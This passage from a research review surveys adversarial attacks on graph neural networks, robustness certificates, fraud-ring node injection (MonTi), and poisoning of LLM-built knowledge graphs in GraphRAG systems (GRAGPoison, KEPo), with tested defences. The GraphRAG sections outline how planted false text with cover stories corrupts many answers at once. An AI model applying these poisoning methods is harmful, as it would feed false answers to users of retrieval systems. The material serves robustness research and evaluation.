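A global attack tries to cause as many errors as possible across a graph, so its main difficulty is choosing which nodes to target. In *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, which introduced PR-BCD, Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) found that the usual loss function leads to poor choices. Most global attacks maximise the average cross-entropy, where each node's cross-entropy is −log p and p is the model's confidence in the node's true class. On large graphs, Geisler and colleagues often saw this loss rise while accuracy stayed the same.

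The logarithm causes the problem, because it keeps rewarding the attacker for lowering a confidence that is already low. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2023) illustrate this in *Towards Reasonable Budget Allocation in Untargeted Graph Structure Attacks via Gradient Debias* with two linked nodes in a two-class problem. Deleting their link lowers one node's confidence from 0.7 to 0.2 and leaves the other's at 0.6. The model now misclassifies the first node, so the attacker should move on to the second. But the slope of the logarithm at confidence p is 1/p, which is 5 for the first node and 1.7 for the second, so the attacker is likely to keep editing around the node that is already misclassified. Each further edit lowers that node's confidence and makes the slope steeper.

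Liu and colleagues remove the 1/p weight by lowering p itself. This also favours some nodes, those near the decision boundary, although they describe it as treating all nodes equally. A network computes p from a raw score for each class, and a small change in the true class's score changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. The gradient with respect to that score therefore has size p(1 − p) under their loss, which is largest at p = 0.5, and (1/p) × p(1 − p) = 1 − p under cross-entropy. This makes the bias of cross-entropy milder than 1/p suggests. A node with a confidence of 0.1 has four times the weight of one at 0.4, but its gradient is only 1.5 times as large (0.9 against 0.6).

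The table shows this calculation for five losses in a two-class network. A larger number means the attack puts more effort into the node. The Carlini–Wagner loss is a common margin-based alternative, and Geisler and colleagues proposed the last two losses in the table.

| Loss | Confidence 0.2 (already wrong) | Confidence 0.6 (nearly wrong) | Confidence 0.95 (safe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
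| Carlini–Wagner | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Confidence p | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 0 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Tanh margin | 0.22 | 0.85 | 0.01 |

Cross-entropy gives the most weight to the node that is already misclassified. Carlini–Wagner ignores that node but gives equal weight to the other two, so in the worst case the attack uses its whole budget on safe nodes without flipping any of their predictions. The last three losses all favour the node that is nearly misclassified.

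Geisler and colleagues prove that, under two assumptions, a loss is ideal if it ignores misclassified nodes and has a larger gradient for correctly classified nodes the closer they are to the decision boundary. The first assumption is that the number of edits needed to flip a node depends only on its margin and grows with it. The second is that no edit affects more than one attacked node. The attacker then flips the most nodes by starting with those that need the fewest edits. For example, if four nodes need 1, 2, 3 and 6 edits, an attacker with a budget of 6 edits can flip the first three, but only one if they start with the node that needs 6.

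The assumption about separate nodes rules out the shared edits and interference in the earlier example. Geisler and colleagues justify it for large graphs and small budgets, where the region around each node is a tiny part of the graph. The proof does not apply when targets are close together, but a gradient attack can still find shared edits because it sums the gradients from every node that an edit affects.

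Masked cross-entropy is ordinary cross-entropy restricted to correctly classified nodes. It made a greedy attack more than three times as strong but barely improved projected gradient descent, the method that PR-BCD adapts to large graphs. Geisler and colleagues suggest that this is because nodes oscillate around the decision boundary. Once a node is misclassified, it drops out of the loss, so when the attack next shrinks its edit weights to fit the budget, the edits that flipped the node lose weight and the node is classified correctly again. The tanh margin loss keeps a useful gradient for a while after the flip, which moves the node a safe distance past the boundary. The new losses can double the strength of an attack, so a model that seems to withstand a global attack with plain cross-entropy may do so only because the attack used its budget inefficiently.

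The effect of a shared budget also depends on the number of targets. With a budget of 5% of the links, Erdogan and colleagues reduced a GCN's accuracy to zero when the test set was very small, but evasion became much harder as the test set grew. Poisoning was less sensitive to test set size, especially on PubMed. With a tenth of PubMed's nodes as targets, the GCN's accuracy was 41% after evasion and 12% after poisoning. On Cora, evasion was slightly more effective, reducing accuracy to 41%, compared with 46% for poisoning.

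The PubMed model was trained with labels for only 60 of nearly 20,000 papers, which may explain the difference. Edits that disrupt what the model learns from those few labels can harm every target at once, like the shared edits in the example. A percentage budget is therefore a poor guide to the strength of a global attack unless the evaluation also reports the number of targets.

### Certificates for one edited graph

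The same question arises when defenders certify predictions. The simplest way to certify a set of predictions is to check each node separately and count those whose prediction provably cannot be changed, even if the attacker uses the whole budget on that node. This count is valid but pessimistic, because it lets the attacker edit the graph differently for each node. *Collective Robustness Certificates* (Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues, 2023) describes a method, first presented in 2021, that requires a single edited graph for all nodes.

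Their method relies on locality. Edits outside the part of the graph that a prediction depends on cannot change it, so the proof for each node has to withstand only the edits inside that part, even if the total budget is much larger. For changes to node features, let b(m) be the number of edits at node m, r the total budget, and p(n) the smallest number of edits that the single-node proof for n cannot withstand. The variable t(n) is 1 if the attacker might flip node n and 0 otherwise. The certificate is the solution of

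minimise |T| − Σ t(n), summing over the targets n

subject to Σ b(m) ≥ p(n) × t(n) for every n, summing over the nodes m that can affect n

and Σ b(m) ≤ r, summing over all nodes m

The first constraint lets the attacker count a node as successfully attacked only if enough edits are placed where they can affect it. The second makes all the nodes share one edit budget. The minimum is a lower bound on the number of targets that survive any permitted attack.

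Suppose 100 accounts form 25 groups of four, and an edit to any account can affect only its own group. The proof for each account guarantees its prediction against up to two edits, and the attacker has three. Taken separately, these proofs certify no accounts, since three edits could change any one prediction. But the attacker can make three edits in only one group, so the collective certificate guarantees that at least 96 predictions stay the same.

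Solving the problem exactly takes too long on large graphs, so Schuchardt and colleagues let the variables take fractional values, which turns the problem into a linear program. The result is still a valid guarantee but can be weaker than the exact one. In the example, all 100 accounts are safe under a budget of two edits, but the linear program counts each of the four accounts in one group as two-thirds flipped and so certifies only 97.3.

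On the Citeseer citation graph, the collective certificate raised the average certifiable radius for deleted features from 7.18 to 351.73. This measure averages all possible budgets, weighting each by the share of nodes certified at that budget, so 351.73 does not mean that a typical node withstands 351 deletions. If every node were safe up to a budget of 100 and none beyond it, the average would be 50. With a different single-node certificate and at most 21 added features per node, the average rose from 17.12 to 971.36. When the attacker could delete both features and links on Cora-ML, counting separate proofs certified half of the nodes against at most 6 feature deletions, while the collective certificate certified half against 39.

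These guarantees give the minimum number of predictions that will survive an attack, but not which ones. A bank may know that at least 96 of its 100 predictions will survive without knowing whether the prediction for Account 1 is one of them. To guarantee the prediction for a particular account, it needs a single-node certificate.

Schuchardt and colleagues' method can also account for local budgets or a limit on the number of nodes the attacker controls, even if the single-node proofs include neither. When the attacker could delete 1,000 links in Cora-ML, allowing only one deletion per node more than doubled the share of certified nodes. If both a local budget and a limit on controlled nodes apply, the certified share stops falling once the global budget is large enough, because those limits keep the attacker from using any more of it.

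Their method brings no improvement when the attacker can add links. A new link can bring any node within reach of any other, so every prediction may depend on the whole graph, and the certificate can't make use of locality. They describe link additions as less relevant in practice, but in the bank's graph, Sam can add links more easily than he can remove them.

### Later collective certificates

In *Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks*, Lai, Pan and colleagues (2024) certify predictions against an attacker who adds new nodes and links. They use randomized smoothing, in which a model classifies many copies of the graph with random nodes and links missing, and the majority vote becomes the prediction. They assume that a message from an injected node flips the target's vote in any copy where it gets through. A prediction is safe if the probability that such a message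 gets through is less than half the gap between the vote shares of the top two classes. The collective certificate then finds how many targets the attacker could threaten with one set of injected nodes.

The table shows the share of 100 correctly classified targets that remained certified under evasion. Each injected node could have up to four links on Citeseer and six on Cora-ML.

| Injected nodes | Citeseer, separate proofs | Citeseer, collective | Cora-ML, separate proofs | Cora-ML, collective |
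|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 97.0% | 100% | 97.8% |
| 50 | 0% | 93.0% | 100% | 94.8% |
| 100 | 0% | 86.2% | 100% | 90.0% |
| 120 | 0% | 84.0% | 0% | 88.0% |
| 140 | 0% | 81.2% | 0% | 86.2% |

The separate proofs all fail at once because each one assumes that the attacker can aim every injected node at its target. They do better at small budgets, where the collective certificate loses a few points because it uses a linear program, as in the example with 100 accounts. Both certificates are valid, so an evaluator can compute both and keep the higher result, as Lai and colleagues recommend.

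These figures rely on heavy smoothing. In the Citeseer results, each random copy of the graph omits each link with probability 0.9 and each node with probability 0.8, so a message from a direct neighbour, whether injected or genuine, arrives in only about 2% of copies. Lai and colleagues excluded settings in which the smoothed model was less accurate than a model without links, but any certified share should still be reported with the model's clean accuracy.

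Other work improves the single-node proofs that go into the collective calculation. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (2022) replaces the strict boundary around each node with a gradual one by adding different amounts of noise to different parts of the input for each prediction. An edit counts for less where there is more noise. The guarantees of Schuchardt and colleagues are a special case of this approach. *Certifying Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks for Node Perturbation* (2024) uses a geometric method to find the largest budget that each node withstands, then combines these limits for the whole graph.

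Poisoning is harder to certify because edits can affect every prediction through training. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) calculates the largest number of test nodes whose predictions an attacker can change with one shared set of false training labels. Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* that this approach handles at most 100 to 200 training labels and applies only to infinitely wide networks, which are a theoretical idealisation.

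Gosch and colleagues' own method divides the links or labels into many parts, trains a model on each part and takes a majority vote. An added or deleted link affects only one part, and therefore only one vote. This is difficult with sparse graphs such as Cora-ML, where using more than 50 parts leaves the models almost no links to learn from. Gosch and colleagues therefore fill in artificial links and labels, which usually restores accuracy to between 70% and 80%.

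Gosch and colleagues count certified nodes one by one, so certifying them together might give a higher count. Suppose five models vote on three accounts. Account 1 gets correct votes from models 1, 2 and 3, Account 2 from models 3, 4 and 5, and Account 3 from models 1, 2 and 4. An attacker who can corrupt one model could flip the majority vote on any one account, so counting them separately certifies none. But no model votes correctly on all three, so at least one account always keeps its correct majority. This gain comes from the attacker having a single budget for all three accounts and does not depend on locality.

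Bhardwaj and colleagues suggested a similar ensemble as a defence for knowledge graph embeddings. The voting argument applies to any type of model, but sparsity would be a serious obstacle there too. With 50 parts, most models for WN18RR would train without any facts about a typical entity.

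## Measured attacks on groups of targets

Joint planning did better in the three-account example because two of the available edits each reached every target. A real attacker gains in this way only if the targets share neighbours, rules or facts. Experiments on fraud rings, knowledge graphs and question-answering systems give some idea of the size of this gain, but most also changed other parts of the attack.

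### Fraud rings that add nodes

Choi, Kim and Whang (2025), in *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks*, studied a case much like Sam's. A ring injects new nodes after a graph neural network has been trained, to make it classify all of the ring's fraudulent nodes as honest. The ring has access to the original graph and some of the labels, but not to the victim model. The researchers' attack, MonTi, uses a surrogate model to plan all the new nodes and links at once.

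Choi and colleagues grouped targets by real ties, whereas earlier injection attacks on several targets had grouped them at random. In a graph of news articles, a group consists of fake articles that the same person tweeted. In a graph of Yelp reviews, it consists of fake reviews by one user, or fake reviews of one product in one month. For an insurer's graph of claims, the company's experts guided the grouping. The average test group has about 12 articles, 5 reviews or 6 claims.

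Targets with real ties tend to have neighbours in common, so a new node linked to one of those neighbours can influence several targets. In a large graph, a random group offers few such places. Common neighbours also complicate the budget. If the budget grows with the targets' links, a neighbour of three targets counts three times. MonTi's budget instead depends on B, the number of distinct nodes among the targets and their direct neighbours:

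new nodes = ρ × min(B, average B of all groups)

The number of new nodes is rounded, with a minimum of one. The share ρ is 5% for news and reviews and 20% for insurance. Suppose three accounts have 40 neighbours each, and 30 of these are common to all three. B counts each node once, so the 30 common neighbours, 30 others and the 3 accounts themselves make 63. At 5%, the three accounts together get 3 new nodes, whereas counting all 120 links would give them 6. Three unconnected accounts with 40 separate neighbours each would get 6 (assuming that the average B is no lower).

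These budgets are still large. For a group of about five fake reviews, the attacker may add an average of 25 nodes and 2,120 links, in a graph where a typical review has about 170 links.

The table shows the share of fraudulent targets that each of three specialised fraud detectors classified as honest when the attacker's surrogate was an ordinary GCN. The second column of numbers is for whichever of four earlier injection attacks did best, and the third is for MonTi.

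| Graph | Detector | No attack | Best earlier attack | MonTi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | CARE-GNN | 48% | 61% | 88% |
| News | PC-GNN | 56% | 66% | 89% |
| News | GAGA | 22% | 26% | 41% |
| Reviews | CARE-GNN | 30% | 35% | 56% |
| Reviews | PC-GNN | 59% | 64% | 94% |
| Reviews | GAGA | 28% | 29% | 30% |
| Insurance | CARE-GNN | 16% | 18% | 19% |
| Insurance | PC-GNN | 16% | 20% | 20% |
| Insurance | GAGA | 16% | 23% | 27% |

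MonTi did best in 25 of the study's 27 comparisons, which include tests on ordinary networks and with a surrogate of the same type as the victim. Some of the detectors were weak before any attack. PC-GNN, for example, missed more than half of the fake articles and reviews. On the insurance graph, neither CARE-GNN nor PC-GNN lost more than 4 percentage points. Choi and colleagues attribute the differences between graphs to density, group size and the type of features. Insurance claims have discrete features, which leave the attacker less freedom.

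Using a surrogate of the same type as the target model did not always strengthen the attack. On the review graph, MonTi raised CARE-GNN's error rate to 56% with a GCN surrogate but to only 32% with a CARE-GNN surrogate. An evaluator who tested only the CARE-GNN surrogate would have concluded that the detector was nearly immune to the attack.

MonTi changed the error rates on fraudulent and honest nodes outside the target group by less than 0.1 percentage points, so a bank that monitored only its detector's overall accuracy would not notice the attack.

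### Larger groups and larger budgets

Choi and colleagues also split the news groups by B and concluded that large gangs are a particular threat. The next table shows the error rate before and after MonTi's attack. The budgets in the second column follow from the formula.

| B | New nodes allowed | CARE-GNN | PC-GNN | GAGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 | 1 | 48% → 59% | 54% → 62% | 16% → 28% |
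| 11 to 1,000 | 1 to 50 | 51% → 83% | 58% → 86% | 12% → 28% |
| Over 1,000 | 50 or more | 55% → 99% | 61% → 98% | 29% → 56% |

The largest groups could add at least 50 times as many nodes as the smallest, so the table can't separate the effect of a group's size from that of its budget. B is also a loose measure of a gang's size, because a few fake articles with many neighbours can have a larger B than a dozen with few neighbours. The result still describes a real danger if big gangs can create more fake accounts, which seems likely.

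Every method had the same budget for the same group, so the comparison with earlier attacks was fair in that respect, but the earlier methods had to be adapted. One had been designed to inject a single node. Another had been designed to attack a single target, and it ran out of memory in most settings. Even when MonTi placed its links at random, it reached an error rate of 80% against CARE-GNN on the news graph, compared with 61% for the best earlier attack, so much of its lead comes from something other than well-planned links. Choi and colleagues present MonTi's ability to divide links unevenly among the new nodes as one of its main advantages, but this added less than 2 percentage points.

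None of these tests measures the benefit of planning for the group as a whole. Measuring it would require running MonTi on each member separately, with a share of the budget, and merging the results. This was feasible because MonTi also works on single targets. With one new node and one link, it made a GCN misclassify 85% of its targets in PubMed. No test used random groups either, so the argument that real ties help the attacker is plausible but untested.

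### Attacking every prediction in a knowledge graph

The attacker in *Untargeted Adversarial Attack on Knowledge Graph Embeddings* has only the training triples and may delete or add a fixed share of them anywhere in the graph. It has no specific targets, unlike a fraud ring that knows which nodes it wants to hide.

Because the attack has no specific target, it looks for patterns that support many predictions. It uses NCRL, which, like AnyBURL, learns logical rules from paths in the graph. A model can learn a rule's pattern from every triple that the rule correctly predicts. The attack scores each triple by the confidence of the rules that predict it and deletes the triples with the highest scores. To add false facts, it takes unreliable rules, makes them worse by replacing one relation with another that often occurs at the same entities, and inserts the triples that the altered rules predict.

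The main experiments edit 10% of the training triples, about 8,700 in WN18RR and 27,200 in FB15k-237. Hits@10 is the share of predictions that rank the correct answer in the top ten. The table shows how much it fell after the edits, as a percentage of its original value. Figures in brackets are for the same number of random edits, and a negative figure means the model improved.

| Model | Type | WN18RR, deletion | WN18RR, addition | FB15k-237, deletion | FB15k-237, addition |
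|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | Embedding | 15 (9) | 13 (6) | 7 (6) | 12 (8) |
| DistMult | Embedding | 15 (9) | 10 (3) | 7 (5) | 5 (−1) |
| ComplEx | Embedding | 15 (8) | 6 (2) | 7 (5) | 4 (−2) |
| R-GCN | Graph neural network | 16 (8) | 0 (2) | 7 (5) | 5 (7) |
| CompGCN | Graph neural network | 18 (10) | 2 (4) | 8 (7) | 1 (1) |
| RNNLogic | Rules | 31 (11) | 19 (5) | 21 (7) | 2 (1) |
| NCRL | Rules | 0 (−4) | 28 (13) | 11 (0) | 9 (8) |

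Deletions did about twice as much damage to the embedding models and graph neural networks on the sparse graph WN18RR as on the dense graph FB15k-237. On FB15k-237, carefully chosen deletions did little more damage than random ones. Chosen additions did little harm to the graph neural networks, and no more than random additions. Deletions harmed these networks more, and R-GCN's performance fell sharply as the share of deleted triples grew.

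The models that predict with rules had the largest losses, but their results also vary the most. The attack gets its rules from NCRL, so when NCRL is also the victim, the surrogate and the victim are the same type of model. Deletions on FB15k-237 lowered NCRL's Hits@10 from 54% to 48% when the attack used NCRL's own rules, but raised it to 56% when the attack used rules from RNNLogic.

Sharing edits among unknown targets required many edits. The WN18RR attack deleted almost three triples for every test fact and lowered DistMult's MRR from 0.39 to 0.33. When Bhardwaj and colleagues knew the targets, one deletion per target lowered it from 1.00 to 0.25. The two falls are not directly comparable, but most of the difference probably comes from knowing the targets.

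The study's own comparison with targeted attacks provides little evidence on this. It adapted those attacks by picking random training triples as targets and using TransE as the surrogate. On WN18RR, the adapted deletion attacks did less damage than random deletion to six of the seven models, but poor results are expected when attacks target different facts from the ones used to measure damage.

Another experiment targeted test facts that TransE had ranked in its top ten. On WN18RR, the rule-based additions lowered the MRR of these facts from 0.42 to 0.37, while the composition attack of Bhardwaj and colleagues lowered it to 0.40 with the same budget. The composition attack is a weak baseline, because in the original study it had backfired against TransE on this graph and the symmetry attack had worked much better.

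### False relations that several questions share

In some question-answering systems, a language model builds a knowledge graph by extracting entities and relations from a collection of documents, then answers questions from that graph. An attacker can therefore edit the graph by publishing text. *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* (2025) describes an untargeted attack, in which small changes of wording distort the whole graph and lead to wrong answers to many questions. Other attacks start from a list of questions.

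GRAGPoison, the attack in *GraphRAG under Fire* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), exploits the fact that different questions can depend on the same relation. For example, questions about how to detect and how to mitigate a piece of malware may both depend on which technique it uses, so one false statement about the technique can spoil both answers. The attacker can add text but can't see the documents or the graph, so they use a language model to guess the relations behind each question. The attack then repeatedly picks the relation that underlies the most questions not yet covered. For each chosen relation, it writes three texts that assert a false replacement and explain why the old fact no longer holds, and adds five supporting entities that make the replacement prominent in the graph.

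The baseline, PoisonedRAG, attacks each question separately with five short texts that state a wrong answer. The table compares it with GRAGPoison on GraphRAG, a system of this kind, when GPT-4o writes the texts. Length is in tokens, the word fragments that language models process. In the first four columns of numbers, any wrong answer counts as a success. The last column is for a version of GRAGPoison that must produce a particular wrong answer.

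| Questions | PoisonedRAG, success | PoisonedRAG, tokens per question | GRAGPoison, success | GRAGPoison, tokens per question | GRAGPoison with chosen answers, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General (MuSiQue) | 58% | 148 | 89% | 122 | 166 |
| Geography | 59% | 154 | 76% | 105 | 174 |
| Medicine | 59% | 165 | 76% | 133 | 154 |
| Cyber-security | 68% | 138 | 96% | 117 | 132 |

GRAGPoison succeeded more often with 16% to 32% less text. Liang and colleagues write in their introduction that it uses 68% less, but the geography result shows that it used 68% as much. When a smaller language model, Llama 3.1-8B, generated the text, GRAGPoison used 37% to 58% less.

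The attack saves less text, or none, when the attacker wants particular answers. Two questions can share the false technique, but each needs its own text connecting that technique to the chosen answer. On general and geography questions, this version used 12% to 13% more text than PoisonedRAG. Its success rates were almost unchanged, at 74% to 95%.

It is harder to say how much of the higher success rate comes from sharing. GRAGPoison did far worse without the supporting entities, and leaving out the claim that the false relation is more recent lowered success by 18 percentage points on average. An attacker could use both techniques for one question at a time, but Liang and colleagues did not run GRAGPoison that way, so their comparison combines the effect of sharing with the effect of more persuasive text. Counting every wrong answer as a success also credits both attacks with any mistakes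 the system would have made without an attack.

### Linking false facts across questions

In *KEPo* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), the attacker can query the system and see its answers, but cannot see its documents or graph. The attacker first writes a separate text for every question, presenting the wrong answer as the latest stage in a made-up history of the subject. In the linked version, the attacker also adds false relations between the main entities of texts whose wrong answers are similar. The texts should then form one large cluster that the system is more likely to retrieve.

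The separate version uses the same method, so this comparison isolates the effect of linking better than any other here. The success rates in the table are averages over three question sets. Local search retrieves individual entities and relations, while global search ranks summaries of whole clusters.

| System | PoisonedRAG | GRAGPoison | KEPo, separate | KEPo, linked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphRAG, global search | 10.7% | 10.7% | 31.7% | 33.1% |
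| GraphRAG, local search | 40.1% | 53.8% | 72.2% | 73.1% |
| LightRAG, global search | 27.2% | 36.9% | 50.3% | 52.1% |
| LightRAG, local search | 33.1% | 49.1% | 65.3% | 67.0% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 45.6% | 46.9% | 61.7% | 62.8% |
| Retrieval without a graph | 79.8% | 79.5% | 79.8% | 80.8% |

Linking added 0.9 to 1.8 percentage points. The linked version also inserts more text, because it keeps all the separate texts and adds the relations between them. Generating it took 732 tokens per question instead of 695. Chen and colleagues report no variation between runs, so some of the gain could be noise, although all six averages moved in the same direction. The benefit levelled off after five linked texts and fell slightly at eight, where the answers had less in common.

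KEPo's much larger lead over GRAGPoison is less informative. Chen and colleagues reimplemented GRAGPoison with one text per target, while the original uses several for each relation and depends heavily on the supporting ones. Even so, the reimplementation beat the separate version of KEPo by 76.3% to 75.1% on MuSiQue questions with LightRAG's local search. The original GRAGPoison study used MuSiQue because its questions are labeled with the relations they share.

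### A test with matched budgets

Yingyan He's master's thesis, *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (2026), directly compares shared and separate poisoning. It tests two attacks, one following PoisonedRAG and the other following GRAGPoison, on a single LightRAG system built on official guidance to the UK's building regulations. The test set has 150 questions with answers such as the minimum width of an escape stair, and each attack could add five passages per question. An attack succeeded only if the system's answer contained the attacker's value and left out the correct one.

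Before any attacks were run, the thesis registered the prediction that shared poisoning would succeed more often than separate poisoning. Shared poisoning had 22 successes out of 150, compared with 33 for separate poisoning. Both rates are far below those that Liang and colleagues report for LightRAG, where PoisonedRAG reached 57% to 63% and GRAGPoison 77% to 95%. The thesis's stricter definition of success probably explains part of the difference. The result covers one system and one language model, so it does not show that separate poisoning is better in general.

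The choice of questions may have put shared poisoning at a disadvantage, because a false relation saves edits only if it serves more than one question. When the thesis divided the 150 questions into two sets, keeping related ones together, it found that 111 had no related question.

### Defences that were tested

The detectors attacked with MonTi include some that filter out dissimilar neighbours. Choi and colleagues suggest further defences, such as looking for groups of nodes that act together, but do not test them. The text-based attacks were tested against more defences. Rewording the user's question lowered GRAGPoison's success rate by at most 3 percentage points, as expected, since the reworded question still depends on the same relation. Letting the language model use its own knowledge lowered the rate by 1 to 6 points. A detector that looks for unusual wording did little better than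 chance on poisoned texts written by GPT-4o. For those written by Llama, it had to flag 60% of the clean text to catch 80% of the poisoned text.

Labelling sources by trustworthiness worked much better. When Liang and colleagues marked the poisoned passages 3 out of 5 and the clean ones 5 out of 5, the attack's success rate on MuSiQue fell from 89% to 46%. But they already knew which passages were poisoned, while an operator would have to judge that from the source.

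Chen and colleagues tested three defences against the separate version of KEPo, and none lowered its success by even 1 point. Two of them look for or override hidden instructions, but KEPo's texts contain only false statements, so the test was easy for the attack. They tested no defence against the linked version, whose unusual connections might be easier to spot.

The thesis tested a filter that drops passages from any document missing from an approved list. The filter stopped attacks without measurably reducing accuracy on clean data. A different layer, which checked answers against their cited evidence, also kept attack success low, but mainly because the system refused to answer 69% to 80% of the poisoned questions. This layer reduced accuracy on clean data by up to 74 percentage points. A low attack success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the refusal rate.

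### When sharing saved edits

The studies differ most in what they compared the shared attack with.

| Attack | Comparison | Equal total budget | Effect of sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonTi | Other attacks on the same group | Yes | Not measured |
| Untargeted attack on embeddings | Random edits, and targeted attacks aimed at other facts | Yes | Not measured |
| GRAGPoison | A different attack on each question | No, it used less text | 16% to 32% less text with GPT-4o, for any wrong answer |
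| KEPo | The same attack without links | No, the links add text | 0.9 to 1.8 points more success |
| Shared poisoning of building regulations | A different attack on each question | Yes, five passages per question | 22 successes instead of 33 |

GRAGPoison's figures show roughly how much overlap an attacker needs. On MuSiQue, each false relation served 3.4 questions on average and used 122 tokens per question, or about 416 tokens per relation. PoisonedRAG could attack 2.8 questions separately with that much text. If a false relation always takes this much text, sharing one saves text only when at least three questions depend on it. Text per question also fell from 143 to 122 tokens as the MuSiQue collection grew to four times its initial size, which Liang and colleagues attribute to more shared relations in the larger graph.

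This estimate covers only the amount of text, and GRAGPoison also succeeded more often. To test whether sharing contributes to the higher success rate, an evaluator would need to run GRAGPoison on each question separately, keep its supporting entities and cover stories, and allow both versions the same total number of tokens. None of these studies included such a test for its own attack.

How many edits Sam's ring needs depends less on the number of alliances than on what they have in common. If the bank's model infers most of the thirty from one shared employer, a few false facts about that employer could hide many of them. If the model infers each alliance from different payments, the ring will probably need about as many edits as thirty fraudsters working alone.

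## Running the evaluation and reading its result

Two evaluators who use the same threat model can report very different results for the same attack, because the results also depend on which targets they pick, how they train the victim model and what they compare the attack with.

Ngo and colleagues measured how much these choices matter for graph neural networks. Their benchmark took 453,461 training runs, 78% of them to choose the models' settings. It covers six published attacks plus a simple baseline, four ordinary and nine defended networks, and six graphs. In the citation graphs Cora, Citeseer and PubMed, linked papers usually belong to the same class. In Chameleon and Squirrel, two networks of Wikipedia pages, linked pages often belong to different classes. The sixth graph, OGB-Arxiv, links 169,343 computer science papers by their citations.

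### One protocol for every attack

Ngo and colleagues made five random splits of each graph except OGB-Arxiv, which has a single fixed split. Each random split used 10% of the nodes for training, 10% for validation and 80% for testing. On each split, they tried every combination of settings in a grid (2,187 for a GCN), kept the one that did best on the clean validation nodes, and trained the model with those settings three times. They also tuned the attackers' surrogates on the validation nodes.

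After each training, the targets were 50 test nodes that the model classified correctly: the 10 with the most links, the 10 with the fewest, the 10 with the largest margins, the 10 with the smallest margins, and 10 chosen at random. Each attack edited the original graph for one target at a time. Each result is an average over 750 attempts, from five splits, three trainings per split and 50 targets per training.

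The baseline, L1D-RND, chooses at random whether to add or delete a link at the target. To add one, it randomly samples nodes and links the target to the one with the most links. To delete one, it samples the target's neighbours and removes the target's link to the one whose immediate neighbourhood has the largest sum of feature values. It needs no surrogate or gradients, and it processes 50 Cora targets in a fifth of a second, while PR-BCD takes over two and a half minutes.

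The table shows the share of targets misclassified after one edit under evasion. Dashes mark attacks that Ngo and colleagues could not complete.

| Attack | GCN, Cora | GNNGuard, Cora | GCN, Squirrel | GCN, OGB-Arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1D-RND (baseline) | 13.2% | 6.3% | 24.9% | 16.0% |
| FGA | 27.9% | 6.7% | 62.4% | – |
| Nettack | 29.6% | 6.8% | 1.9% | – |
| PGD | 29.3% | 6.8% | 47.7% | – |
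| PR-BCD | 32.1% | 8.1% | 69.9% | 23.3% |
| SGA | 26.3% | 8.4% | 52.0% | 36.7% |
| GOttack | 28.5% | 8.4% | 13.3% | – |

On the plain GCN for Cora, PR-BCD flipped 241 of the 750 predictions and Nettack flipped 222. Results varied by about 4 or 5 percentage points between runs, if the published spreads for the GCN are fractions, as they seem to be. The 2.5-point gap is therefore weak evidence that PR-BCD is the better attack, and Nettack did slightly better under poisoning. The gap between Nettack and the baseline, L1D-RND, is much clearer. L1D-RND follows a crude rule and flipped 99 predictions, so Nettack's more careful search added about 16 points.

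On GNNGuard, every attack scored between 6% and 9%, and the best beat the baseline by only 2 points. These low scores may be due more to the weakness of the attacks than to GNNGuard's robustness, since Mujkanovic and colleagues did far more damage to it with adaptive attacks.

The L1D-RND baseline was the strongest attack in 19 of 45 evasion tests on defended models for the three citation graphs. The other attacks could have chosen the same edits, so in those tests their searches failed to find a better option that L1D-RND found with a crude rule. An evaluator who left out the baseline would have overestimated the defence's robustness.

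Nettack did well on Cora but flipped only 2% of the targets on Squirrel, where PR-BCD flipped 70%. Averaged over budgets and ordinary networks, Nettack ranked first among the seven methods on the citation graphs and close to last on the Wikipedia graphs. An attack's rank on one kind of graph is therefore a poor predictor of its rank on another.

GNNGuard's result on Chameleon was even more misleading. No attack changed any prediction at any budget, because GNNGuard had deleted every link in the graph. The misclassification rate counts only targets that the model classified correctly before the attack, so a model that ignores links gets a perfect score however inaccurate it is. A robustness figure should always be reported with the model's accuracy on the clean graph and the accuracy of a model that uses no links.

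### Targets with many links

Zügner and colleagues tested Nettack on 40 nodes per run: 10 with the largest margins, 10 with the smallest and 20 chosen at random. This became the usual way to choose targets. Ngo and colleagues object that it can leave out nodes with many links, which are much harder to attack. The table shows the average misclassification rate of the four ordinary networks under Nettack, FGA and PR-BCD, again in the evasion setting.

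| Links at the target | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 88% | 84% | 61% | 31% | 18% |
| Citeseer | 84% | 83% | 47% | 35% | 1% |

The decline is uneven (Cora papers with 12 links have a rate of 47%), but it is large enough that the mix of targets determines the overall rate. Suppose an evaluator attacks 40 Cora papers. If 30 of them have two links and 10 have ten links, these rates give an average of 71%. If 10 have two links and 30 have ten, the average is 44% with the same attack and model.

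Choosing some targets by their number of links lowered misclassification by 10 points on average, and by 15 on PubMed. The effect varied by attack, and PR-BCD's misclassification rate against a GCN on PubMed fell by 26 points with three edits. With one edit, the six published attacks were within 7 points of one another on PubMed, so a difference of this size could easily change their ranking.

Ngo and colleagues conclude that evaluations overstate both the strength of attacks and the fragility of the networks when they ignore how many links each node has. This result is partly due to their budget rule, which allows one to five edits at every node. Fixed budgets do the most damage to nodes with few links. Nodes with many links can also be fragile if the budget grows with the number of links, as Nettack's near-total success on the densely linked PolBlogs graph showed.

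The new selection is more varied than the old one, but it is still not a representative sample because it deliberately takes targets from the extremes of the graph. Nettack's 29.6% therefore does not mean that one edit could flip 29.6% of Cora's nodes. An evaluator can estimate that figure by drawing targets at random, or by calculating a rate for each group and weighting it by the group's share of the graph. A bank could weight by money instead, since an error on a busy merchant's account may cost more than one on a dormant account.

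### Tuning the victim

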